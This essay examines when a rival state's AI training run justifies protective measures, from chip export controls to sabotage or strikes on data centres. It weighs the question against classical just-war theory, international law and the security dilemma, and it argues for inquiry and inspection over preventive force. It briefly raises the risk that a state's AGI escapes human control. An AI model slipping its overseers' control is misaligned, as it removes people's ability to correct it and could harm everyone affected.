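# When a rival's readiness to compete should trigger protective measures in an AI race

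## What is the question, and who is racing whom?

An AI race is a contest in which states or companies each try to build more capable artificial intelligence before the others do. The goal that worries governments most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all of them. A state that fears what a rival would do with such a system may take protective measures against the rival's AI project, from securing its own models to bombing the rival's data centres. The question is whether the rival's readiness to compete should be enough to trigger those measures, or whether the state should first see hostile preparation or an attack under way.

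Suppose the government of Country B announces that it means to lead the world in AI, and its engineers later start a very large training run. B has attacked no one. Country A, its main rival, learns of both facts and must decide what to do, if anything.

A could be reacting to B's disposition to compete, meaning its readiness to race or to fight if the occasion arises. The announcement is evidence of that disposition. A could also be reacting to B's capability (its chips, electricity and engineers) or to B's acts, which so far are a speech and a computation on B's own soil. People easily confuse these three because the training run bears on all of them. It is something B has done, it adds to what B can do, and A may read it as proof that B meant what it announced, but none of that makes the run hostile.

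If capability alone is enough to trigger protective measures, A must take them against every rich country with a stock of chips, including its friends. If disposition alone is enough, A must take them even against a country with grand plans and no means of carrying them out. And if A waits for a hostile act, the first such act may decide the race.

Whatever A decides, it will want a trigger, which is evidence or an event that sets off a protective measure under a rule fixed beforehand. In the rule "If B's run passes a certain size, we stop selling B chips", the trigger is the run passing that size. A minister's growing unease about the run may lead to the same embargo, but it isn't a trigger because no rule fixed beforehand links it to the embargo.

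### What a training run makes, and why a rival might fear it

A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months on many chips, in which an AI model learns its abilities. The model starts as an enormous collection of more or less random numbers. The chips repeatedly give it examples or tasks, measure how far its output falls short, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The result is a file that its makers can copy, running as many copies at once as they have chips for. The file is not a weapon in the way a warhead is, and its makers may not know quite what it can do until they test it.

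*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China. The state that has it might grow its economy faster, gain influence over the world's information, field new military capabilities, or lose control of the system. The fifth way is through the political effects that would follow from the other four. Loss of control differs from the rest because it could hurt A badly even if B's leaders wished A well, so fear of it gives A a reason to care about B's pursuit of AGI whatever B's disposition.

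Another fear is that B will pull ahead too fast for A to respond. If B's new model can do AI research, B can use it to build the next model, and a small lead may quickly become a large one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how a version of this idea took hold among American officials after the release of ChatGPT. In this version, AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would dominate for good. Anyone who accepts all of this believes in an extreme first-mover advantage and will want A to act early.

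The last step, from AGI to lasting dominance, is the weakest. CNAS points out that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a cost competitive with other methods, and that this might not work. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes the same point against Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who holds that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in the best models would become military domination, and why model capabilities should be decisive while manufacturing, energy and alliances count for little. These are fair questions, and those who expect lasting dominance should answer them. But no one has seen a state try to convert AGI into power, and CNAS calls its own analysis "informed speculation". Experts also disagree about whether racing makes the world less stable. In Perry World House's *The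 Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could improve strategic stability.

### What Country A could do

A's options form a rough ladder. On the lower rungs A leaves B's project alone, and on the upper ones it damages it.

| Measure | A plain example |
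|---|---|
| Hardening | A guards the files that hold its own best models, so that B's spies cannot copy them. |
| Reassurance | A tells B about its own large training runs in advance and lets B's inspectors check. |
| Restraint | A postpones its own next large run. |
| Denial | A forbids its firms to sell advanced chips to B. |
| Covert sabotage | A's hackers slip faults into B's run, so that it crashes or yields a worse model. |
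| Armed attack | A fires missiles at the data centre where the run is going on. |

Protective measures include reassurance and restraint because B may be racing out of fear of A. In that situation, which theorists call the security dilemma, the steps one side takes to make itself safer leave the other less safe, and A can protect itself by giving B less to fear.

The United States already practises denial by restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, call export controls on semiconductors a centrepiece of American AI policy. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The United States imposed these controls without waiting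 for an attack by AI, so the trigger for denial is in practice already well short of hostile acts, whether or not that is right.

The most extreme measures are still at the planning stage. The think tank CNAS advises the United States to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Jacob Stokes, a deputy director there, has said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres, which amounts to asking them to define a trigger. Under a separate proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

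If A does strike, it will want to call the strike preemptive. Preemption means striking first against an attack that one believes is imminent, while prevention means acting against a threat that one expects to grow later, when no attack is imminent. A strike would be preemptive if A's agents learned that B's hackers were inside A's power grid with orders to shut it down on Friday, and A hit them on Thursday. It would be preventive if A struck because the model B is now training might let B do such things at will in two years. As the case stands, any strike on B's run would be preventive, even if A has little time to act. The run may finish next week, and the model file can then be copied to a hundred places, so A may have only days in which a strike would do any good. A's opportunity would be about to end, but A knows of no attack that B has planned for next week.

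### Where the two races stand in late 2026

Two real races lie behind the case, one between countries and one between companies.

In the first, B's announcement has a close counterpart. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recounts that China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. But the United States can also be B. In 2024, the top recommendation of a US congressional commission was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* criticized the recommendation as resting on threadbare evidence. The recommendation was advice, not government policy, but a planner in Beijing looking for signs that the United States was disposed to compete is unlikely to have ignored it.

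The United States is well ahead in capability, at least in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They used the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined that with Huawei's chip sales. They arrived at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even when a data centre is visible from orbit, outsiders can estimate its capacity only roughly, and they can't tell from the images what its chips are computing.

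Comparisons broader than one site against another also show the United States ahead. Somala and Bye put Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The gap is much smaller in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, where Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count about 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and over 24 in China. The figures do not conflict, because gigawatts measure the buildings and their power supply, which China has in plenty, and not the quality of the chips. Despite the shortage of chips, Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier of the global model race, citing recent releases such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.

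OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the race between companies, with DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance among the Chinese contenders. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year. A company that fears a rival has fewer ways to escalate than a state does. It can harden its systems, open itself to inspection or hold back a model, but it cannot lawfully sabotage a competitor or physically attack it.

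The clearest evidence of how fast all of them are moving comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that bear on AI research and development, and found that these abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Both findings are bad news for Country A, because its estimate of what B's run might produce goes out of date while A is still discussing it, and each new estimate is harder to make than the last.

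Some evidence also supports the idea that AI could speed up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a separate METR assessment of Anthropic. METR found that capabilities there were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and judged that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. This is far from lasting dominance, but it does mean that a lead can help a lab extend that lead to some degree, which makes the fear of B's run harder to dismiss than it was two years ago.

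### Is China racing to AGI at all?

The United States and China may not be racing toward the same goal, since a country can try to lead the world in AI without trying to build AGI first. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races between the two countries, including races to spread AI through the economy and to shape the world's AI technology. They think the United States may have a narrow lead in the race to AGI and a far more precarious position in the others. If China cared only about those other races, it would still be competing hard.

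Several specialists broadly agree that China is not racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy built around long-term development. Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow who testified to a US House committee in April, said that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use, not to achieve AGI. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *China’s AI Strategy*, most delegates at the 2025 session of China's legislature and its advisory body regarded AGI as a distant goal, though some had cheered for an AGI "moonshot" the year before. Brookings finds that Chinese companies talk about AGI less than American ones do, but notes exceptions including the founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba,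 both prominent figures.

Others draw the opposite conclusion. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* states flatly that the two countries are in a race to build AGI and that China's government shares the goal. Jamestown Foundation (2025) finds AGI-linked targets in the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, and argues that Beijing pursues frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as parts of a single policy. If that is right, much of the sceptics' evidence is weaker than it seems, because China could be promoting adoption and seeking AGI at the same time.

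Part of the dispute has been over a Chinese term in the 2017 plan that could mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. The milder reading was safe at the time, but ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that it no longer is, because the Five-Year Plan of 2026 lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. Country A should be a little reassured by the article's report that, although more and more Chinese scientists see self-improving AI as a route to AGI, they do not expect the sudden, software-driven intelligence explosion that people in Silicon Valley talk about.

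CNAS considered four interpretations, or "lenses", of what is happening inside China and declined to choose between them. It called China's approach "a messy and still-developing mix of all the lenses". In its view, AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet", and it might never be. This seems the best reading of the evidence, since the later documents lean further towards AGI than the earlier ones. It also makes disposition hard to use as a trigger, because well-informed people could not agree in 2025 whether China had that disposition, and it may have changed by the time the evidence is clearer.

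American debate often skips this difficulty. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America should slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The claim that China won't slow down is about a rival's disposition, and Thompson has heard many people in and around the AI industry rely on it just after saying that they are no experts on China. A government could test this claim by asking, now that the two countries' leaders have agreed, in Beijing in May 2026, to set up a channel for talks on AI.

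## How much of a threat justifies acting first: a disposition, a preparation or an attack?

Suppose A asks, gets an evasive answer, and concludes that B means to race and would fight to win. Whether A may then act depends on how much of a threat justifies striking first, which philosophers and lawyers have disagreed about since at least the sixteenth century. Some thought a rival's known disposition was enough, others wanted visible preparations, and on the strictest modern reading of the law the victim must wait for the attack. They were writing about armies, so it takes some work to determine what each view would let A do about a computation.

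### Hobbes on war and weather

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), set a very low threshold for acting first. In chapter 13 he imagines people living with no common power to keep them in order. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining forces with others. This equal ability gives them equal hopes, so when two of them want something that only one can have, they become enemies. They can foresee this, so they distrust one another. Hobbes calls this distrust "diffidence" and concludes from it that the most reasonable way to be safe is "anticipation", which means mastering as many others as one can, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to be a danger.

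Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. People who would be content to stay within modest bounds can't hold out against them for long by defence alone, so they have to expand too. Not knowing whether B's leaders would stop once they were safe is therefore enough reason for A to expand, even if A doesn't think they are wicked.

Hobbes then compares war to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. War likewise lies "not in actual fighting, but in the known disposition thereto", and it lasts as long as there is "no assurance to the contrary", so a period without fighting can still be part of a war.

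On this view, A and B may already be at war, though neither has fired a shot. Hobbes holds that nothing can be unjust in such a condition, so A could use any measure on the ladder, including missiles. But B must have a known will "to contend by battle", and B announced that it would lead the world in AI, not that it would fight. Hobbes's argument connects the ambition to lead with a will to fight only if A and B want something they cannot both enjoy. Lasting dominance through AGI would meet that condition, but a lead in using AI in factories and hospitals may not. A Hobbesian planner in Washington therefore needs to know which of these China is pursuing, which is disputed.

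The planner also needs to show that assurance is missing. Hobbes defines war by a known disposition to fight and the absence of assurance, and peace returns when either ends. He closes the chapter with the passions that incline people to peace and the "convenient articles of peace" that reason suggests. In the next chapter he writes that people ought first to seek peace, as far as they have hope of obtaining it, and may turn to the means of war when they cannot. A government that strikes without having sought assurance has not followed the first half of the rule it relies on.

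A Hobbesian can reply that assurance between states is worthless. Hobbes thought that covenants without the sword are only words, and no higher power can enforce an agreement between A and B. This is a serious objection to trusting B's promises, but a weaker one to relying on inspections and other evidence that A could check for itself, if such evidence is available. Hobbes also did not think that kings who lack a common master must conquer one another. He describes them as gladiators, with "their weapons pointing, and their eyes fixed on one another", and lists their forts, frontier guns and spies. He calls this a posture of war, but adds that it does not bring the misery that lawless individuals suffer, because the kings' subjects can go on working behind the forts.

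Hobbes's argument is also hard to extend to a strike on a data centre because anticipation, as he defines it, makes one safe by leaving no rival power standing. A missile strike on one training run would leave B with its engineers, most of its chips and a new reason to fear A. By Hobbes's reasoning, A would then have to master B altogether, which it can't do if B has nuclear weapons. The chapter also describes everyday precautions that hurt no one. To show how much people distrust one another, Hobbes points out that a man arms himself for a journey, locks his doors at night and locks his chests even inside his own house.

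### Acting on power alone, or on fear

Immanuel Kant went further than Hobbes in one respect, because he did not always require a disposition to fight. *The Science of Right* (1797) describes two ways a state can threaten another before injuring it. It can prepare armaments, which gives the other state a right of prevention, or it can merely grow formidably in power by acquiring territory. Kant held that a powerful neighbour's condition can wrong a weaker state "prior to any action at all", and that in a state of nature the weaker state could rightly attack.

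Capability alone would then be enough, which seems to make B's training run a legitimate target. But Kant is describing a lawless condition that he thinks states ought to leave, and he says they use the right of war to bring about something closer to a legal order. Territory is also a poor analogy for computing power, since B can train a model without taking anything from its neighbours. The most awkward problem for American readers is that the right belongs to the weaker state, which in computing power is China.

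Two years earlier, in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant had drawn a different lesson from much the same observation. He argued that standing armies constantly threaten other states because they always look ready for war, and that those states enlarge their own armies in response. Eventually peace becomes a heavier burden than a short war, and states go to war to end the expense. He proposed abolishing standing armies over time.

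Alberico Gentili, an Italian jurist who taught at Oxford, based the right to act first on fear (Panizza, 2005, *Political Theory and Jurisprudence in Gentili's De Iure Belli*). His 1598 book has a chapter on defence "on grounds of expediency", which meant making war out of fear that we may ourselves be attacked. Some Roman lawyers held that only an actual and evident danger could justify fear. Gentili thought private-law definitions had no place in so important a public question, and he quoted a Roman maxim in reply: "One must not dictate to any one what he is to fear."

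Taken literally, this lets A attack whenever it is afraid. Gentili seems to have noticed the problem, since he then said that no general rule about fear is possible and instead advised, as a matter of political prudence, opposing rulers who are both powerful and ambitious. His examples were the Ottoman Turks and the Spanish, whom he accused of plotting universal dominion. He asked whether the rest of Europe should wait until they took up arms, and preferred that others unite against them in time. He admired Lorenzo de' Medici for keeping the Italian powers in balance.

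B has growing power and an announced ambition, so by this maxim A could act now, ideally with allies. But B could say the same of A. Gentili accepted that consequence because, as Panizza explains, he thought people could rarely know which side in a war was right, so it was better to assume that each had a plausible claim and let victory decide, as in a duel. His position is consistent, but it makes a bad rule for two frightened states, because it allows each to strike the other on the same evidence and gives neither a reason to wait.

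### Vattel: ask first, then weigh the danger

In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss diplomat and jurist Emer de Vattel tried to let states act on some fears but not on every fear. He held that an increase of power can never, "alone and of itself", give anyone a right to take up arms against the state that gains it. A state that grows by good government, inheritance or free election injures nobody. Others may take up arms only if it has the will to do harm as well as the power.

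He then relaxes much of this restriction. He says a state's neighbours may almost always assume it has the will to oppress them if it could do so with impunity. They may therefore treat first appearances as sufficient evidence, especially if the state has already shown injustice, pride or ambition. If a stranger in a forest aims a musket at you, you don't have to wait for him to fire before concluding that he means to harm you.

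Vattel holds that the right to head off a danger is "in a compound ratio" of its probability and the size of the evil, meaning that the two are multiplied. In his view, a state that risks only a slight loss should wait until the threat is certain, but when its survival is at stake, its precaution "cannot be extended too far".

This rule would allow A to strike on almost no evidence if the feared harm is large enough, as it may be with superintelligence, because even a tiny probability then gives a large product. The formula also leaves out the harm a strike would do and whether it would work. Let *p* be the probability that B's run leads to the disaster A fears, *H* the harm of that disaster, *s* the chance that a strike would avert it, and *W* the expected harm from striking, including the war that might follow. On these terms alone, striking is better than waiting only if *s* × *p* × *H*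 is greater than *W*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the disaster would do 100 units of harm and has a 10% chance of happening, and that a strike has a 50% chance of averting it. The strike then prevents 5 units of harm on average. If it also carries a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would do 100 units of harm, it causes 10 units on average, and A should not strike. If asking B for an inspection had just a 20% chance of averting the disaster, it would prevent 2 units on average and might do almost no harm. Other numbers would give other answers, but when both sides have nuclear weapons, striking and not striking both risk catastrophe, and Vattel counts only the harm that a strike might avert.

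Vattel's own leading example does little to support his principle. When the last Habsburg king of Spain died in 1700 and left his throne to a French prince, the other powers fought to keep the prince out because they feared his grandfather, Louis XIV. The prince became king anyway, and Vattel, who had just defended the principle the other powers acted on, concedes that "their policy was too suspicious".

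The more useful part of Vattel's account is his procedure for responding when a neighbour at peace builds fortresses on the frontier, fits out a fleet and fills its military stores. A state should first ask the neighbour for an explanation. If it has good reason to doubt the neighbour's sincerity, it may demand securities, meaning guarantees of good conduct. Refusing them is ample evidence of sinister designs. But if the neighbour has never behaved treacherously and the two have no quarrel, the state should accept its word while taking prudent precautions.

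Under this procedure, the announcement and the run would not justify an attack by A on B. A could ask what B was training the model to do and propose, for example, that inspectors watch the tests. If A had fixed the rule beforehand, B's refusal of a reasonable request could serve as a trigger. It would be an imperfect trigger, because B might refuse for fear that inspectors would steal the model or find out how far behind B was. A fair test of whether a request is reasonable is whether A would agree to it if B asked.

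### Grotius and Locke: how settled must the hostile intent be?

Gentili's best-known critic was the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, whose *The Rights of War and Peace* appeared in 1625. In its chapter *Defense of Person and Property*, he says that people may kill to avert a danger only if it is immediate. They may act when an assailant seizes a weapon with an apparent intention to kill, without waiting for the blow. But they may not kill someone who has only formed a plot to poison them or have them condemned on false evidence, because knowing of the plot gives them a chance to stop it by other means.

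Grotius applies the same thinking to states. He grants that fear of a neighbour's growth may make it expedient to fight now if a state already has a just cause, but the fear is not itself a just cause. The mere chance of future injury gives no right to attack, because no one is ever completely secure. He recommends relying on divine providence and "defensive precaution" against uncertain fears. Panizza finds that Grotius does let a ruler forestall distant violence, but only indirectly, by punishing a wrong that the other side has begun and not finished.

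A later passage, reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war*, sets the standard of proof. A state must be sure, "with a moral Certainty", that its neighbour has both sufficient forces and a full intention to injure it. Moral certainty is the confidence that practical affairs allow, as opposed to mathematical proof. A is nowhere near morally certain about B, because it doesn't know what the model will be able to do and has no evidence that anyone in B's government has decided to use the model against it. So A may not strike, though it may guard its own models and harden its power grid as much as it likes.

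Grotius also uses the example of a gladiator, but to make the opposite point from Hobbes. Quoting the Roman author Aulus Gellius, he says that a gladiator entering combat must kill or die, but that people in general face no such harsh necessity and do not have to injure others to avoid being injured. Much of the argument about AI depends on whose picture is more accurate. A and B are in something like the gladiators' position if whoever builds AGI first will dominate for good, but not if the loser can catch up or get by in second place. The evidence for lasting dominance is thin, which favours Grotius but does not settle the matter.

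John Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), likewise refused to treat insecurity as war. A person enters a state of war by declaring, in word or action, "a sedate settled design" on another's life, not by a passionate outburst. People who live without a common judge are in the state of nature. Locke says some men have confused this with the state of war, though the two are as far apart as peace and violence. Most readers take the remark to be aimed at Hobbes.

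B's speech about leading the world in AI is calm and settled, but it declares no design on anyone's life, so Locke would seem to forbid A to strike. But Locke also holds that anyone who tries to get another person into his absolute power enters a state of war with him. The attempt declares a design on that person's life, since someone with absolute power could do as he pleased. This is why Locke lets a traveller kill a robber who has not hurt him. The traveller can expect a man who would take his liberty by force to take everything else once he has him in his power, and the law may arrive too late to repair the loss.

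A government that believes in lasting AI dominance will find Locke's argument attractive, because it can say that a rival seeking dominance is seeking absolute power over it. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because Locke's robber is already using force on the traveller, while the rival is running computers on its own territory. But how governments describe their aims still matters. An American executive order of January 2025 made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The phrase presumably referred to market share and military advantage, but a nervous reader in Beijing could take it to mean absolute power over China.

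### Walzer's sufficient threat

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer thought that a state could sometimes strike before an attack was imminent, but that fear of a shifting balance of power was far from enough to justify it. The state must face what he calls a sufficient threat, which has three elements: a manifest intent to injure, a degree of active preparation that makes the intent a positive danger, and a situation in which waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly magnifies the risk. His model case was Israel's first strike against Egypt in 1967.

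The first element, intent, is missing in B's case. Walzer says that boasting by political leaders is not in itself a threat, and B's announcement is barely a boast about force. The second, preparation, is doubtful. A training run prepares something, but the same run could yield a model that designs drugs or one that finds weaknesses in A's power grid, and even B may not know which until it tests the model. The third, urgency, may well be present, since A could lose its chance to interfere within days. But all three must be present, so urgency does not make up for the missing intent.

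Walzer adds that the military preparations of an ordinary arms race do not count as a threat unless they break a limit that the parties have agreed, formally or tacitly. A and B have no such limit on training runs. If they had one, and A caught B secretly exceeding it, the run would be much better evidence of hostile intent than the same run without a limit, though A would still need to show that waiting was dangerous. An agreed limit would therefore be valuable even to a government that expects its rival to cheat.

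### The *Caroline* and the UN Charter

Lawyers have treated a formula from the *Caroline* affair as the classic test of when a state may strike before it is attacked. In December 1837, during a rebellion against British rule in Canada, a British force crossed the Niagara River, then seized and burned the American steamer *Caroline*, which had been supplying the rebels. Britain pleaded self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, answered in 1841 that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

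A's case fails nearly every part of the test. A has many options, from asking questions to withholding chips, and it has time to deliberate. It would come much closer to meeting the test if it had intelligence that B's hackers would shut down its power grid on Friday.

The wording of the 1945 UN Charter is stricter. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force against other states, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read those last words literally, so that a state must wait for an attack before using force. Others hold that the word "inherent" kept the older customary right, including the *Caroline* test. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice left open whether a state may act before an attack, because neither side had raised the question.

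The disagreement hardly matters for B's training run, since there has been no armed attack and no one has evidence that one is imminent. A's lawyers would do better with a more generous modern reading, based on the last window of opportunity. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, most of the legal experts would let a state act when an attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim will lose its chance to defend itself effectively unless it acts. A could argue that its last window closes when B's run finishes. That meets half of the test, but A has no evidence that B is clearly committed to an armed attack.

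### Stretching "imminent"

In September 2002, a year after the 11 September attacks, the Bush administration tried to change the standard in its National Security Strategy. It accepted that states could lawfully defend themselves against an imminent attack. But it said that lawyers had tied imminence to a "visible mobilization of armies, navies, and air forces", while terrorists and hostile states might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. The United States would therefore "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to such enemies. The administration argued that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting early, even if the time and place of the attack remained uncertain.

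This is close to Vattel's compound ratio without his preliminary questions. Its factual premise, that signs of an attack are harder to see, was reasonable and is more so for AI. An army takes weeks to mobilise and is visible by satellite, but satellite images don't show what a data centre is computing, and a cyberattack may give no warning. But it doesn't follow that A has a wider right to strike. If signs of an attack are harder to see, A has less evidence about B's intentions, and a shortage of evidence is an odd reason to widen that right. Once a threat can be called "imminent" with no known time, place or decision to attack, the word no longer separates preemption from prevention.

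A panel of senior statesmen and officials appointed by the UN secretary-general responded to the strategy in 2004. They accepted force against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response was proportionate. They said a state with good evidence of a more distant threat should take it to the Security Council, which can authorise action. The panel rejected a unilateral right to preventive force because "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." This approach is weak in the case of AI because the United States and China can each veto any action the Council proposes.

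In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban considers what would happen if every state could invoke a doctrine of preventive war. Rivals usually have some grounds to fear each other's future strength, so each would have permission to attack. Each would also know that the other had permission, which would give it more to fear and a stronger reason to attack first. The doctrine would thus create some of the threats it was supposed to remove. Governments would also be acting on long-range forecasts about enemies they already disliked, and would often get them wrong, though how often is an empirical question. Because wars are so terrible, a rule that makes them more frequent is bad even if a few preventive wars would do good.

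Luban made an exception for preventive war against a rogue state, which he identified by its militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of violence to match, and a growing capacity to pose a real threat. B's run is evidence only of the growing capacity. To use the exception, A would have to point to things B had already done, and forecasts about what B's model might do would not help.

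An advocate of acting early can answer that Luban's calculation changes if missing one threat could kill everyone, because extinction is worse than even a hundred needless wars. This argument has some force, more than it would have had in 2004, but it works only if the rule would actually prevent extinction. Two nuclear-armed states with permission to bomb each other's data centres would also risk catastrophe. And if the fear is that B will lose control of its model, B's leaders have as much reason as anyone to prevent that, so talking to them is more promising than it would be if they were planning an attack.

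### Do milder measures need a licence?

All these writers were asking when one state may do something to another that would ordinarily be a grave wrong. But many of the measures A might take do not wrong B. If A encrypts its model files, tells B about its own runs or postpones the next one, it takes nothing that B had a right to. Ordinary uncertainty about B is enough to justify such measures. A does not need to prove that B has even a hostile disposition, just as Hobbes's householder does not need evidence against a particular burglar before he locks his door.

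Denial needs more justification. Vattel offers one when he discusses a neighbour who is growing dangerously strong but has done nothing wrong. He rules out war but says gentler means are "at all times lawful". The weaker states may form an alliance. They may also favour one another in trade and shut out the state they fear, which has no just complaint, since everyone may grant favours as he pleases. That fairly describes American controls on advanced chips. Modern lawyers reach a similar result through retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal duty and so requires no earlier wrong by the other side. A would still have to check that denial didn't breach its trade treaties.

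A measure can be unwise even when A needs no justification for taking it. Vattel observed that when one prince keeps a large army in peacetime, his neighbours have to do the same, and he complained of the expense to them. Denial may also convince B that A intends to hold it back permanently. Whether A has a right to take a measure is a separate question from whether the measure will reassure or alarm B.

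Covert sabotage is harder to classify. It may kill nobody, and A might see it as a mild alternative to missiles. But if it did severe enough damage to property on B's soil, many lawyers would call it a use of force, and A would again have to justify it under Article 51. Most would call less severe damage a violation of B's sovereignty, though Britain has argued since 2018 that international law has no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. A state may normally respond to a wrong with an otherwise unlawful act, which lawyers call a countermeasure. The 2001 articles on state responsibility, by the UN's International Law Commission, allow countermeasures only against a state that has already broken an international obligation, and B breaks none by training a model at home. The remaining plea is necessity, which would again require A to show that the peril is imminent, and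 also that it is grave and can be averted in no other way.

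## Why can rivals who want only to be safe see each other's training runs as threats?

Suppose government A starts a large training run only to avoid falling behind, with no plan to use the model against anyone. Government B's planners can see the power lines and chip deliveries, but they can't see A's intentions, so they order a bigger run to be safe. A's planners had feared this response and now feel sure that B means to dominate them. Both governments now have more to fear, even though each wanted only to be safe.

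The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced it to the lack of any authority above groups that live side by side, and called the result a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation", which can start even when no group is an aggressor.

The English historian Herbert Butterfield developed much the same idea in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950) and a book the following year. He imagined two old enemies locked in a room, each with a pistol. Both would like to throw the pistols out of the window, but neither can think of a safe way to do it. Butterfield thought that people in this position know they mean no harm but forget that the other person can't see inside their mind, so they mistake the other's fear for a pretence or a sign of malice.

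According to Nicholas Wheeler's *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008), Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders escaping this condition, while Herz thought adversaries could learn to understand behaviour that had looked hostile to them. If Herz was right, A should ask whether B's run is a response to A's before treating it as evidence of hostility.

### When the dilemma is mild and when it is severe

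In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis observed that people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars, while states often lack such harmless ways to protect themselves. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but a navy strong enough to do that could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. Good intentions did not remove this threat, because a government can't bind its successors.

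In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether outsiders can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. Attack has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than defending one's own. Combining the two factors gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
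|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Frightened states arm as aggressors do, and striking first pays. Nearest case: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it. | The dilemma remains, but rivals can often all be fairly safe. Nearest case: most of history. |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning. Imagined case: nuclear powers that rely on submarines which an enemy can find. | Doubly stable. Aggressors give themselves away and would probably fail. Imagined case: nuclear powers that rely on submarines which nobody can find. |

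An arms race can die down or escalate depending on whether defence or attack has the advantage. Suppose A adds 10 units of military strength and, because defence is more effective, B needs only 6 more to be as safe as before. If each side keeps responding in that ratio, A then adds 3.6, B adds about 2.2, and the race dies down after they have added about 25 units in total. If attack is more effective and B needs 12 units to offset A's 10, each response is larger than the last, and the race continues until one side runs out of money or starts a war.

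In a crisis, a state that would much rather have peace may still attack if the side that strikes first is likely to win and it fears that its rival is about to strike. Where defence is stronger, the same state can prepare its defences and wait.

If attack and defence also look different, a peaceful state can show it is peaceful by what it builds. Jervis cites Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, who reasoned in January 1939 that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, so it could not want more arms for defence. Chamberlain was right, but states often get such inferences wrong because they underestimate how much they frighten others.

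Before the First World War, Europe's leaders expected the next war to be as quick and easy as Prussia's victories in the 1860s and 1870s. But trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood the weapons they already owned, they would have been in the safest of the four worlds, and no one would have had a reason to strike first in the summer of 1914. Instead, they believed they were in the most dangerous one and acted accordingly.

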